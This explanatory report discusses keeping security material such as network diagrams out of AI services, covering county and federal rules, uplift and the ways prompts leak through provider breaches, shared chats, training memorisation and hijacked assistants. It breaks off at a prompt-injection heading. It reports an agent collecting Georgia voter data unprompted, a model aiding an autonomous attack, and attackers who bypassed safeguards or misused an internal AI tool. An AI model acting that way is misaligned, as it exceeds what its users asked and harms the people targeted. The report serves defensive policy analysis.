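# Withholding sensitive security information from AI systems, and the evidence on whether it helps attackers

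## What security information is at issue, and how can an AI system come to hold it?

Security information describes how an organisation is built, protected or run in a crisis, and could help someone attack it. Examples include network diagrams, equipment lists, source code and emergency plans. Organisations have long limited who may see such material, and since chatbots became common they have also had to decide whether to share it with AI systems. Some now withhold it by keeping it out of an AI system's prompts, connected files and training data, or off the public web, where an attacker's AI could read it. People disagree about whether this protects anyone, largely because they disagree about how much current AI helps an attacker, and how much more it helps one who already has the information.

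Suppose a county election office in the United States has a drawing of its network that shows the voter registration server, the staff's email machines and the firewall between them. The office has no security specialist, and an employee wants a chatbot to look for weak points before the next election. The request is sensible. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents a tool that reconstructs the layout of an industrial system from pictures of diagrams and then works out the threats to it. The 14 security practitioners who assessed the tool found it useful. Vendors also pitch AI to election offices directly. Microsoft (2025), for example, showed officials tools for proofreading ballots and blacking out personal data.

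Whether the employee may do this depends on the county. Alachua County, in Florida, forbids staff to give a chatbot sensitive or business-specific information. Deschutes County, in Oregon, drew up a policy that lets all staff upload documents to an approved tool, which detects some kinds of sensitive data and sometimes removes them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) tells election offices to secure their network diagrams. Its guide covers leaks through rubbish bins, social media and public records requests, but not through chatbots.

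### What the material contains

A network diagram shows which machines exist, how they connect and where the barriers between them are. An asset inventory lists the equipment, often with its maker, model and software version. An intruder usually gets in through an unimportant machine and has to find a way from there to an important one. The diagram shows the way, and the inventory shows which machines run software with known flaws. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists gathering information about a victim's network topology, both physical and logical, as one of those methods.

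The concern is greatest for operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and trains. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), CISA and eight partners, from seven countries in all, group network diagrams and asset inventories with logic diagrams and schematics. They describe this information as having "enduring value" and as highly valuable to adversaries. A water plant may keep the same layout for decades, so a stolen diagram can stay useful far longer than a stolen password, which an office can change in a minute.

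Configuration files hold the settings of individual devices, such as which traffic a firewall lets through and which accounts may log in, and sometimes they hold passwords. Lists of known vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can exploit) are more revealing, because someone has already found the flaws. CISA's election guide includes a training scenario in which someone has emailed the results of a vulnerability scan or a penetration test (an authorised trial attack) to an untrusted party.

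There is good evidence that attackers want configurations and diagrams. In 2024 the Chinese state-backed group Salt Typhoon broke into one US state's Army National Guard network and took administrator credentials and network diagrams. It also took a map of locations throughout the state, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo described in Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025). ITPro's *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’* reports that, more widely, the group took 1,462 configuration files from about 70 government and infrastructure bodies in 12 sectors. According to the memo, as quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, at least one stolen file later "informed their compromise of a vulnerable device" at another US government agency. Nothing in this reporting connects the thefts to AI.

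Source code is the human-readable text from which programmers build software. An attacker can search it for flaws and for passwords or keys, which programmers sometimes leave in it. Unlike a diagram, code usually applies to more than one place, since a flaw in it exists wherever the software runs. Developers also publish a great deal of code so that others can reuse and check it.

A continuity plan sets out how an organisation keeps working when its normal sites, staff or systems fail. It might name the backup site, the order in which staff restore services, how long each service can stay down, and who makes decisions if the director can't be reached. An extortionist could use it to pick the system whose loss would do the most harm, or to disable the backup first. But the plan need not explain how to break in.

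Election procedures mix public and sensitive information more than the other materials do. They cover how ballots travel, where equipment is stored and who holds the keys, and much of this appears in public manuals and training videos. CISA describes manufacturers' webstores and local training manuals that showed pictures of the physical keys to voting equipment, some clear enough to identify the type of key or reproduce it. CISA also wants election offices to restrict access to floor plans that show where they keep sensitive equipment.

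### Site facts, general knowledge and public records

Much of what an attacker needs is general knowledge that isn't specific to any county, such as how phishing works, how intruders get past a badly set firewall, and which flaws researchers have announced in a common product. Models have learned a lot of this from public text, so an election office that guards its own files still cannot prevent attackers from using a model to understand it. For example, the North Korean group Kimsuky used language models to better understand publicly reported vulnerabilities, according to an entry that MITRE (2020) has since updated.

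Inside information consists of facts about one particular target that an outsider could not readily find. Huang and colleagues use the example of FrostyGoop, malicious software that cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for two days. Public reports outline the heating system, including its zones, its controllers and the protocol that connected them. They omit the makers and firmware versions of the devices, the internal subnets, the firewall rules and the exact position of the remote access gateways. Someone who wanted to attack a similar system would have to obtain those details for that system.

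A fact can be specific to one site and still be public. Election offices, for example, answer public records requests, and CISA calls transparency a vital part of running elections. Public facts do not count as inside information, however sensitive they look and whatever legal label they carry. But facts that are harmless individually can be sensitive when combined, a problem known as aggregation. CISA warns election offices that adversaries piece together emails, websites and contract proposals in this way. AI makes this easier, which changes what counts as inside information. A fact buried on page 90 of a procurement file was hard to find when a person had to read the file, but is much easier to find now.

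### Four routes into an AI system

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. Most people use models through an AI service, which an outside provider runs and offers as a chatbot, a programming interface or a feature of office software. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands or fetching web pages, as well as answering questions. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Security information can reach any of these systems by four routes, and withholding it means something different for each route.

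Most simply, someone types the material into an AI service or uploads a file. According to Hansen of MeriTalk, Politico reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had put sensitive but unclassified material into a public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, setting off several automated security warnings. CISA answered that he had permission, that departmental controls were in place and that the use was "short-term and limited". Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask for a list of the documents and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them. The files were contracting documents, and neither the news report nor the letter describes an attacker obtaining them. In cases like this, the user decides whether to withhold the material, and an employer can support withholding with a rule or a block. Withholding can also be partial.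 The county employee could remove the names and addresses from the diagram, or give it to an open-weight model running on the office's own computer.

An assistant connected to internal files can receive sensitive information without anyone uploading it. When an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot a question, the software searches the organisation's emails, chats and documents, adds what it finds to the question, and sends everything to a language model. Microsoft calls this step grounding. An employee who asks for help preparing for an audit may therefore send the network diagram to the model without opening it. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, Copilot searches only material that the user has permission to view, and that material is not used to train the underlying models. If the whole county can open the folder containing the diagram, Copilot can use the diagram to answer anyone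 in the county. Administrators can withhold information by tightening permissions and labelling files. Under the right policy, Copilot will not summarise a labelled document, according to Microsoft's guidance, though it can still give the user a link to it. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* describes how an intruder who is already inside the organisation's systems can put questions to the same assistant.

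The third route is training, since a developer may use what people type to train a later model. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading US companies and found that all of them train on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out. Anthropic used to train on such chats only with the user's express agreement, but *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that from September 2025 it trains on them unless the user opts out. These findings concern consumer chatbots. Business products can carry other terms, as Microsoft's do, so a diagram may become training data if an employee enters it through a private account but not through the office's licensed one. Organisations can keep information out of training mostly through account settings and contracts, which they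 have to arrange beforehand because deleting the original file does not change a model that has already learned from it. CISA and its partners raise the same concern about industrial sensor readings, which would normally soon stop being of interest but may persist "(statistically)" in a model trained on them.

On the last route, the organisation publishes information and an attacker's own AI finds it, without the organisation using AI at all. In March 2026 MITRE added an entry to its catalogue, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), for attackers who use AI to gather, combine and analyse public information about their targets. It records that APT42, a group linked to Iran, used language models to search for official email addresses and build target lists, and that Kimsuky used them to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts to approach with deceptive emails. Both examples concern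 people and organisations more than network layouts. MITRE considers the practice hard to stop with preventive controls because it happens where the victim cannot see it.

An AI agent can collect public records without being asked to, even when no attacker is involved. Wickert and Groves (2026), in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, report that Anthropic's Claude retrieved voter data from the state of Georgia without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic and the state both confirmed that the agent reached only public data, and Anthropic specified that the agent retrieved aggregate counts, which anyone can derive from files the state provides for a fee. A ban on staff use of chatbots would not have prevented this. To keep such data from AI agents, an election office would have to remove it from the web or redact it before release, and the office may have no legal right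 to do either.

### Uplift and the information effect

Two quantities help in judging whether any of this matters. Uplift is the rise in an attacker's success, speed or reach caused by access to AI, compared with the same attacker without it. The word itself is neutral, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, and defenders can have uplift too. The comparison is the part that people forget. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures harmful uplift against the documents, search engines and ordinary software that a determined person already has, so a chatbot that repeats what a search would have turned up provides next to none. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses one form of it as a ratio:

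efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success without AI

A value of 1 means that AI made no difference to the chance of success.

The information effect is how much inside information increases an attack's success when the attacker and the model stay the same. A researcher would measure it by giving the same agent the same target twice, once with the network diagram and once without. The following figures are invented, only to show how the two quantities relate.

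| Chance that the attack succeeds | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 10% | 25% |
| Attacker with AI | 20% | 60% |

For an attacker without the diagram, AI doubles the chance of success, an efficacy uplift of 2. The information effect is 15 percentage points without AI and 40 points with it, so AI makes the diagram much more useful to an attacker. If an attacker with AI but no diagram succeeded 55% of the time instead of 20%, the uplift would rise to 5.5, but the information effect with AI would fall to 5 points because the agent would work out most of the layout itself. AI would then be a much greater threat to an election office, but hiding the diagram would help much less. Evidence that models are good at hacking therefore does not settle whether withholding information works.

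The dispute is over whether an attacker can get information that an AI system holds or can find, and whether that information then helps the attacker. The answer to the first question may differ by route, and it has to account for how attackers already get such material. Salt Typhoon took its diagrams from the networks themselves, and no rule about chatbots would have stopped it. The second question concerns the information effect, which may well be large for a firewall configuration and small for a continuity plan. Withholding the diagram protects the county only if the answer to both questions is yes, and even then the office has to weigh that protection against the weak points the chatbot might have found.

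## What do current rules tell organisations to keep out of AI services?

An employee deciding whether to share a network diagram with an AI service can usually rely in part on rules set by an employer, a regulator or a contract. The most direct official advice is the guidance on operational technology that CISA and eight partner agencies, including the British and Australian cyber security centres, published on 3 December 2025. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and water plants. The guidance is advisory and sets no penalty for operators who ignore it.

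In section 2.2, the agencies tell operators to reduce risk by "not sharing sensitive data with AI models", especially where an outside party hosts or controls the model, as in a public cloud. Network diagrams and asset inventories come first in their list of engineering data to protect. This material has lasting value to adversaries, and the agencies give two more reasons for caution. A foreign provider may have to obey its own government even when that harms the customer. An operator that gathers its industrial data in one place for an AI system also gives an intruder the information needed to target particular equipment.

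The same agencies still expect operators to share a good deal of data. In their worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead using past sensor readings and maintenance records. Those records name the machines they cover, so they already contain part of an asset inventory. The company must protect the combined data in transit and in storage, and log every access to it. Elsewhere the agencies suggest sending data out of the industrial network to a separate AI system, so that the system never has standing access to the plant. They also want operators to negotiate contracts that say whether a vendor may train on the data and where it will be stored, and to ask whether the product can run on site. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine, summarised the advice for the press by saying that operators should adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh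 the risks (NSA, 2025), which leaves that judgement to the operator.

In 2023 the British Cabinet Office told civil servants never to enter classified or sensitive information, or anything that revealed the government's intentions, into public chatbots. The ban covered security information only as one of many kinds of sensitive information.

### Local government policies

City and county AI policies for staff vary in whether they mention security information. *Use of Generative AI*, an October 2025 draft policy from the City of Augusta, Georgia, lists internal security procedures and confidential operational data as prohibited information, alongside court records and Social Security numbers. The city's IT department explains that public AI tools may store or reuse what people enter and so expose it to unauthorised parties. It advises staff to assume that anything they type will become public.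 Employees could lose their jobs for a serious violation.

It is unclear whether Augusta's draft rules would let staff enter confidential data into an approved AI tool. Staff may upload city documents to a platform that the IT department has approved, but the ban on confidential data covers generative AI tools in general and makes no exception for the approved one.

In February 2026, the commissioners of Williamson County, Texas, adopted an *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that lets staff use Microsoft Copilot Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise through county logins. Staff may not use free accounts for county business, since the providers "could use, sell, or share information without the County's consent". Even in the approved tools, they may not enter eight types of protected data. Most of these come from privacy law, such as health, payment card and student records, and none of them names network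 diagrams or emergency plans. The last type, "other legally confidential information", would cover some security material, such as computer network vulnerability reports, which are confidential under Texas public records law. Staff could still enter a diagram that no law protects, although the county tells them to leave things out when in doubt.

Williamson County also restricts AI by purpose. Staff may not use generative AI for conducting elections, voter registration, or structural and infrastructure engineering. The election ban would probably prevent an election worker there from using a chatbot to check the office's network, regardless of how sensitive the network drawing was.

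Sonoma County, California, sets separate rules for each product. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Use Authorizations & Restrictions* (2026) allows staff to enter public, internal and confidential data, except criminal justice information, into Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and ChatGPT Business. Staff may enter only public data into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, including the paid Plus and Pro plans, so the limit depends on whether the service has consumer or business terms. They must also opt out of model training on the consumer versions. Before entering county data into Copilot Chat, they must check for a green shield, which confirms that they are using the business version.

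Sonoma lets staff paste a confidential document into ChatGPT Business but doesn't let them connect the service to county email, OneDrive or SharePoint, so a person has to choose each document. When staff need that kind of connection, the county prefers Copilot, which runs inside the county's own Microsoft account. A department head must also approve every tool, so an election office could still refuse one that the county permits.

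These three places, along with Alachua and Deschutes counties, are examples and not a survey, but they show that two local governments with the same worry about providers can reach opposite decisions about the same kind of file.

### Federal labels on security information

A county mostly decides for itself what counts as confidential, but federal law imposes duties on holders of security information with certain labels. These labels all predate chatbots, so the holder has to work out what each one means for AI.

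Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the broadest label. It covers unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, including information about weaknesses in computer systems. The label sets conditions on the systems that hold the material, but does not forbid processing it with AI. Companies that hold CUI generally follow a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which requires them, among other things, to limit access to authorised users. Defence contractors have long had to use cloud providers that meet the government's "moderate" security level or an equivalent. A consumer chatbot would not meet these requirements, but a certified service might.

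"For official use only" is an older marking that agencies put on unclassified documents they did not want to release. Each agency defined it differently, and the government created Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) partly to end the resulting confusion, but many files still carry the old marking. The marking alone is little help in deciding whether a document can go into an AI service, so an employee has to check the agency's own policy.

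Sensitive Security Information is information about transport security, including airport security programmes, screening procedures and vulnerability assessments. Federal regulations allow people who hold it to share it only with "covered persons" who need to know it, such as airport operators, airlines and their contractors. An AI provider with a contract to process the material might qualify as a covered person, but the operator of a free chatbot probably would not.

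Critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) has the most detailed terms. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate power grid, releases it to people with a legitimate need. The label covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information, according to FERC's *Electronic CEII Request Form*. Anyone who wants access must first sign one of the agreements in FERC's *Step 1*. Under the general agreement:

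- A recipient may discuss the information only with other people whom FERC has authorised to receive the identical information.
- The recipient must store it securely, in line with standards such as NIST's, where only those people can reach it.
- Notes and derivative material fall under the same restrictions if they disclose the information.
- The recipient must report a breach within two business days, and violations can bring fines of up to $25,000 a day.

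The general agreement does not mention AI. Read literally, it would stop a recipient from pasting a grid diagram into a chatbot if the provider's staff could read the conversation, because FERC has not authorised them. A model's summary of the diagram would carry the same restrictions as the diagram. The agreement does let recipients use the information as a foundation for advice to others. Using a model on the recipient's own secure computer looks much easier to fit within the agreement's terms, but FERC would have to confirm this.

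Much grid information carries no such duties. ISO New England, joined by five other grid operators and eight utilities, points out in its *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) that the label applies only to information a federal agency generates or receives. Grid operators, developers and consultants constantly exchange the same kind of material under what the petitioners call a patchwork of inconsistent protections. FERC has not updated the rule since 2016. The petitioners want a stronger standard agreement, with an officer of each recipient organisation attesting that the organisation follows its terms.

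### Approved services for federal agencies

Federal employees increasingly have an alternative to public chatbots. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services for government use and sorts them into classes. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity was the first company to earn a Class C certificate, roughly equivalent to the old "moderate" level, under the full version of a faster process. ChatGPT already held a Class C certificate from the pilot phase. Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B certificate, comparable to the old "low" level, and Anthropic had a product partway through. No service had yet reached Class D, the equivalent of "high", through the faster process.

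Purchasing has moved just as quickly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, agreed terms for ChatGPT through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of testing, Tucker (2026) reported at the end of August in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

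Certification concerns how a service protects its customers' data, and it offers little guide to the harm its model could do to others. In August 2026, agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of those models had helped carry out an autonomous digital attack only weeks earlier.

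GSA also sets duties for AI suppliers in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that subcontractors take on these duties only if they handle government data. Hosting and support companies may have only the access that the contract makes necessary. An earlier draft, GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, defined government data as all system inputs and outputs, including logs and metadata.

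According to Will, the new clause also defines "government usage context" as the traces an agency leaves by using AI, if they show how the agency operates or would let someone draw a significant conclusion about work it has not made public. Traces that are harmless individually count if they reveal this together, so GSA has brought aggregation into AI contracts. For example, if an agency's staff asked a chatbot 40 questions about backup power at one building, the list of questions would reveal something even if nobody had uploaded a plan. Few of the other rules deal with this. An Augusta employee who obeyed the draft policy and uploaded nothing confidential could still leave such a trail.

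The clause applies when the government buys AI, but usually not when a contractor uses AI internally. If an engineering firm gave an agency's floor plan to its own chatbot, any limits would generally come from the label on the plan or other terms in the firm's contract.

### The CISA uploads

In the best-known lapse, Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, reportedly gave contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in 2025. At the time, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred most employees from using the tool, and CISA, which is part of DHS, blocked it by default. Gottumukkala had a temporary exception, according to Hansen. Freestone (2026), in *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, says that there were at least four documents and that they included material marked "for official use only". Freestone links to a letter from Senator Grassley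 as the source, but the letter doesn't give a number.

Automated alarms alerted DHS to the uploads but did not prevent them. The dates remain in dispute. CISA says Gottumukkala last used the tool in mid-July, whereas Politico reported warnings as late as the first week of August. DHS then opened a review into whether anyone had improperly exposed federal information, according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), and Gottumukkala went over the uploads with senior officials. In February 2026 Grassley asked for an unredacted copy of the findings and for the records behind the permission. Later that month DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026).

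OpenAI received material the government had not meant to release, but neither Hansen nor Grassley gives evidence that it went any further. Contracting papers are also less useful to an intruder than a firewall configuration would be. But the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring, because DHS and OpenAI hold the records that would show whether the material spread. Uploading the same files to the certified service that OpenAI sells agencies under government terms would have raised much less concern.

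### Material, provider or contract

The table applies these rules to one network diagram. For the energy agreement, the diagram shows part of the power grid and came from FERC. The operational technology guidance would not advise putting such a diagram into a consumer chatbot, and the other rules would not allow it. The rules differ on putting it into the approved service.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What mainly decides | May the diagram go into an approved service? |
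|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Nobody | The material, then who hosts the model | Preferably not, above all if an outsider hosts it |
| City of Augusta (draft) | City staff | The material | Unclear |
| Williamson County | Staff, contractors and vendors | The account, the purpose and the type of data | Yes, unless it is legally confidential or the work is for an election |
| Sonoma County | County staff | The product and its terms | Yes, with a department head's approval |
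| FERC | Anyone who signs the agreement | Who can see the material | Only if nobody without authorisation can see it |

The newer and more detailed rules tend to rely on contracts with AI providers. Sonoma County and GSA both assume that staff will use AI with sensitive material, and they try to limit by contract what the provider may do with it. This is practical because employees can more easily check which product they are using than judge whether a document would help an attacker. But it also requires a great deal of trust in the provider, because a contract that forbids training on sensitive material can't guarantee that nobody will break into the provider's systems.

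These rules make almost no use of evidence of uplift. Augusta, Williamson County and Sonoma County cite confidentiality, because a provider may keep, reuse, sell or train on what staff enter. CISA and its partners go further and say that adversaries value diagrams highly, but section 2.2 cites no experiment or attack showing how much a diagram helps someone who has AI.

The closest thing to an argument about uplift comes from the power industry. ISO New England and the other petitioners quote a warning that a group of grid planners, the Eastern Interconnection Planning Collaborative, gave FERC in 2020. The planners conceded that certain grid data might not have been enough to help anyone plan an attack in the past, but argued that advances in technology and the spread of information about cyberattacks could now let someone use the same data to exploit weaknesses in the grid. They made this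 argument two years before ChatGPT appeared. The petitioners present the concern as still valid but offer no measurement of it.

Confidentiality gives a county grounds to keep diagrams away from a careless AI provider, whether or not AI helps attackers, because a leaked diagram would help an attacker who had never used a chatbot. Evidence that AI helps attackers would matter in deciding how strict to be with a careful provider, but Augusta and Sonoma County have little besides their own caution to guide that decision.

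## How could information given to an AI service reach an attacker?

A diagram that an employee gives to an AI service could reach an attacker in six main ways. An attacker could break into the provider or find files that the provider has left exposed. A stored conversation could end up on the public web. The provider could train a model on the diagram, and the model could later repeat it. An attacker could take over an employee's account or the organisation's own assistant. An attacker could also trick an assistant into sending out internal files. The organisation might also have to release its prompts under public-records law. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

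### Breaches and exposed files at the provider

A model has to read a prompt to answer it, so the provider's servers normally hold the text in readable form at least while the model runs. Many applications send their requests to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes them on to inference providers, the companies that run the models. Every company along the way can see the whole prompt and answer. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that the inference providers' practices determine whether anyone logs a prompt and who gets to read it.

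Dragos, an industrial security company, ran the best test so far of whether outsiders read prompts. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Each prompt contained web links and login credentials that existed nowhere else, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team found breaches at three providers. None of the three knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and the earliest breach dated from mid-July.

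In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and they tried some of the stolen keys within hours. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Dragos* that they also had requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so they must have had access to the point where requests entered the system. In the other two breaches, the attackers took some requests marked for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider does not routinely store prompts after answering them. This setting reduces what attackers can find in storage, but it doesn't prevent them from copying prompts as they arrive.

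Some prompts leaked without any break-in. On one marketplace, where each request goes to the cheapest seller, sellers could read customers' prompts by switching on logging. Dragos saw private individuals on home internet connections open the secret links and try the passwords by hand. Another aggregator was sending part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers, so they could not avoid it.

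A Chinese AI lab's system also opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. One link appeared in a company chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos did not name the lab. The Chinese developer MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). MiniMax said it had switched the mechanism off on the affected routes. It also said it had found no sign that prompts or answers reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

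OpenRouter reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model. The research found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

Two providers have described how attackers reached their customers' prompts. At Together AI, a coding agent accidentally published an access token, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests to one model from 21 October to 8 November.

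Customers may not know which company holds their data. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used a company called Fireworks AI to classify users' chats and to run some open-weight models. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on 2 November that attackers had obtained a small set of data, which turned out to be only synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that they might have obtained customer data too, and Notion then found chat transcripts in the stolen set. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected. Most transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, and none included the results of the assistant's tool calls. If a user had typed a firewall's settings into a chat, the transcript could still have exposed them, and it might well have named the organisation.

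An attacker can get files without breaking in if the provider has left its storage open. In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews found an exposed store of files belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reports that the files included business documents. Cybernews did not confirm that anyone malicious had found them.

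Theft from a provider is therefore a realistic danger, especially with cheap services that pass prompts through several companies. The evidence is weaker for diagrams than for passwords, and none of these accounts describes an attack that used a stolen diagram. The thieves in the Dragos test and at Together AI looked for credentials, which they could use immediately, whereas a diagram takes work to exploit. But a thief can read a diagram without setting off any alarm, so a test like Dragos's would miss it.

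Most of these incidents also involve companies that host open-weight models, not the business versions of Copilot and ChatGPT that Williamson and Sonoma counties approved. Large providers can behave unexpectedly too. Dragos saw one big US company reopen a secret link more than two months after a single request, though that is far less serious than a breach.

### Stored and shared conversations

Most chatbots keep a history of conversations, and many let users share a conversation by creating a link to a web page, which a search engine may find. In the summer of 2025, Fast Company reported that Google's results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had made discoverable by ticking a box. OpenAI soon removed the option. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Those users had pressed a share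 button, but many probably did not realise that they were publishing the conversation.

A network diagram would leak this way only if an employee shared the conversation, which is unlikely for any one file. If that happened, an attacker would need only a search engine, or an AI that searches the web, to find it. An organisation can largely prevent this by using a business account in which administrators restrict sharing to colleagues.

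Users cannot always rely on deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or those with a zero-retention agreement. Zero retention did little against the live interception that Dragos found, but it helps here because a provider cannot lose a conversation it never stored or hand it to a court.

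### Training and later recall

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of its training text, which can include users' chats. It mostly learns general patterns, but it can also learn some passages so well that it reproduces them word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Extraction means getting such a passage back out of the model, which researchers often do by supplying the opening words and letting the model continue.

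Language models can memorise passages from their training data, and researchers have extracted some of these passages by querying the models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained people's names and contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

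Language models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. Many developers now remove duplicates before training, partly for this reason.

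Newer work on books fits the same pattern. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues extracted nearly all of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, after bypassing its safeguards. Famous novels appear on the web many times, in full and in quotations.

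A model also has limited room. Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. If that holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity is:

8 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

Developers train models of that size on perhaps 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes a token. That is more than 10,000 times what the model could store, so it cannot keep most of the text word for word.

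A county's diagram would probably appear in the training data once, if at all. To extract it, an attacker would have to guess how the document begins and then tell real firewall rules from ones the model made up. Extracting a single upload this way looks like the least likely of the six routes. The risk is higher if staff paste the same description of the network into hundreds of prompts, or if a vendor trains a small model repeatedly on one organisation's files. Such a model needs the same protection as the files. A contract that forbids training on uploads closes this route as long as the provider obeys it.

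### Hijacked accounts and internal assistants

An attacker with an employee's password can read the employee's chat history, which may contain everything the employee has uploaded, without breaking into the provider. In 2023 the security company Group-IB reported finding saved ChatGPT logins on more than 100,000 infected devices. An assistant connected to internal files can be even more useful to an intruder, who can ask it for the network diagram without knowing which folder to search. A second login check and a short chat history reduce the danger from a stolen password, but neither helps much once an intruder controls the employee's computer.

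On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in one of the largest thefts on record. They used a victim's own AI tool in the theft. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies involvement.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report. The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's responsibilities and who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download malicious software. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal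 AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element of the hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reuse of credentials and an overly broad permission, and says that "none of it required a model". Segal was commenting from outside the company, but Binance's timeline also shows that the attackers spent months on ordinary deception before they touched the AI tool.

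Segal says the tool helped the attackers reach more computers but does not describe it as a source of documents, so the theft is better evidence about assistants that can take actions than about assistants that can read files. It is still relevant to a county office because a rule against public chatbots would not have affected an internal tool, and an intruder who controls an employee's computer can usually do whatever that employee's assistant is allowed to do. Restricting which files the assistant can open and which actions it can take limits the damage.

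### Prompt injection

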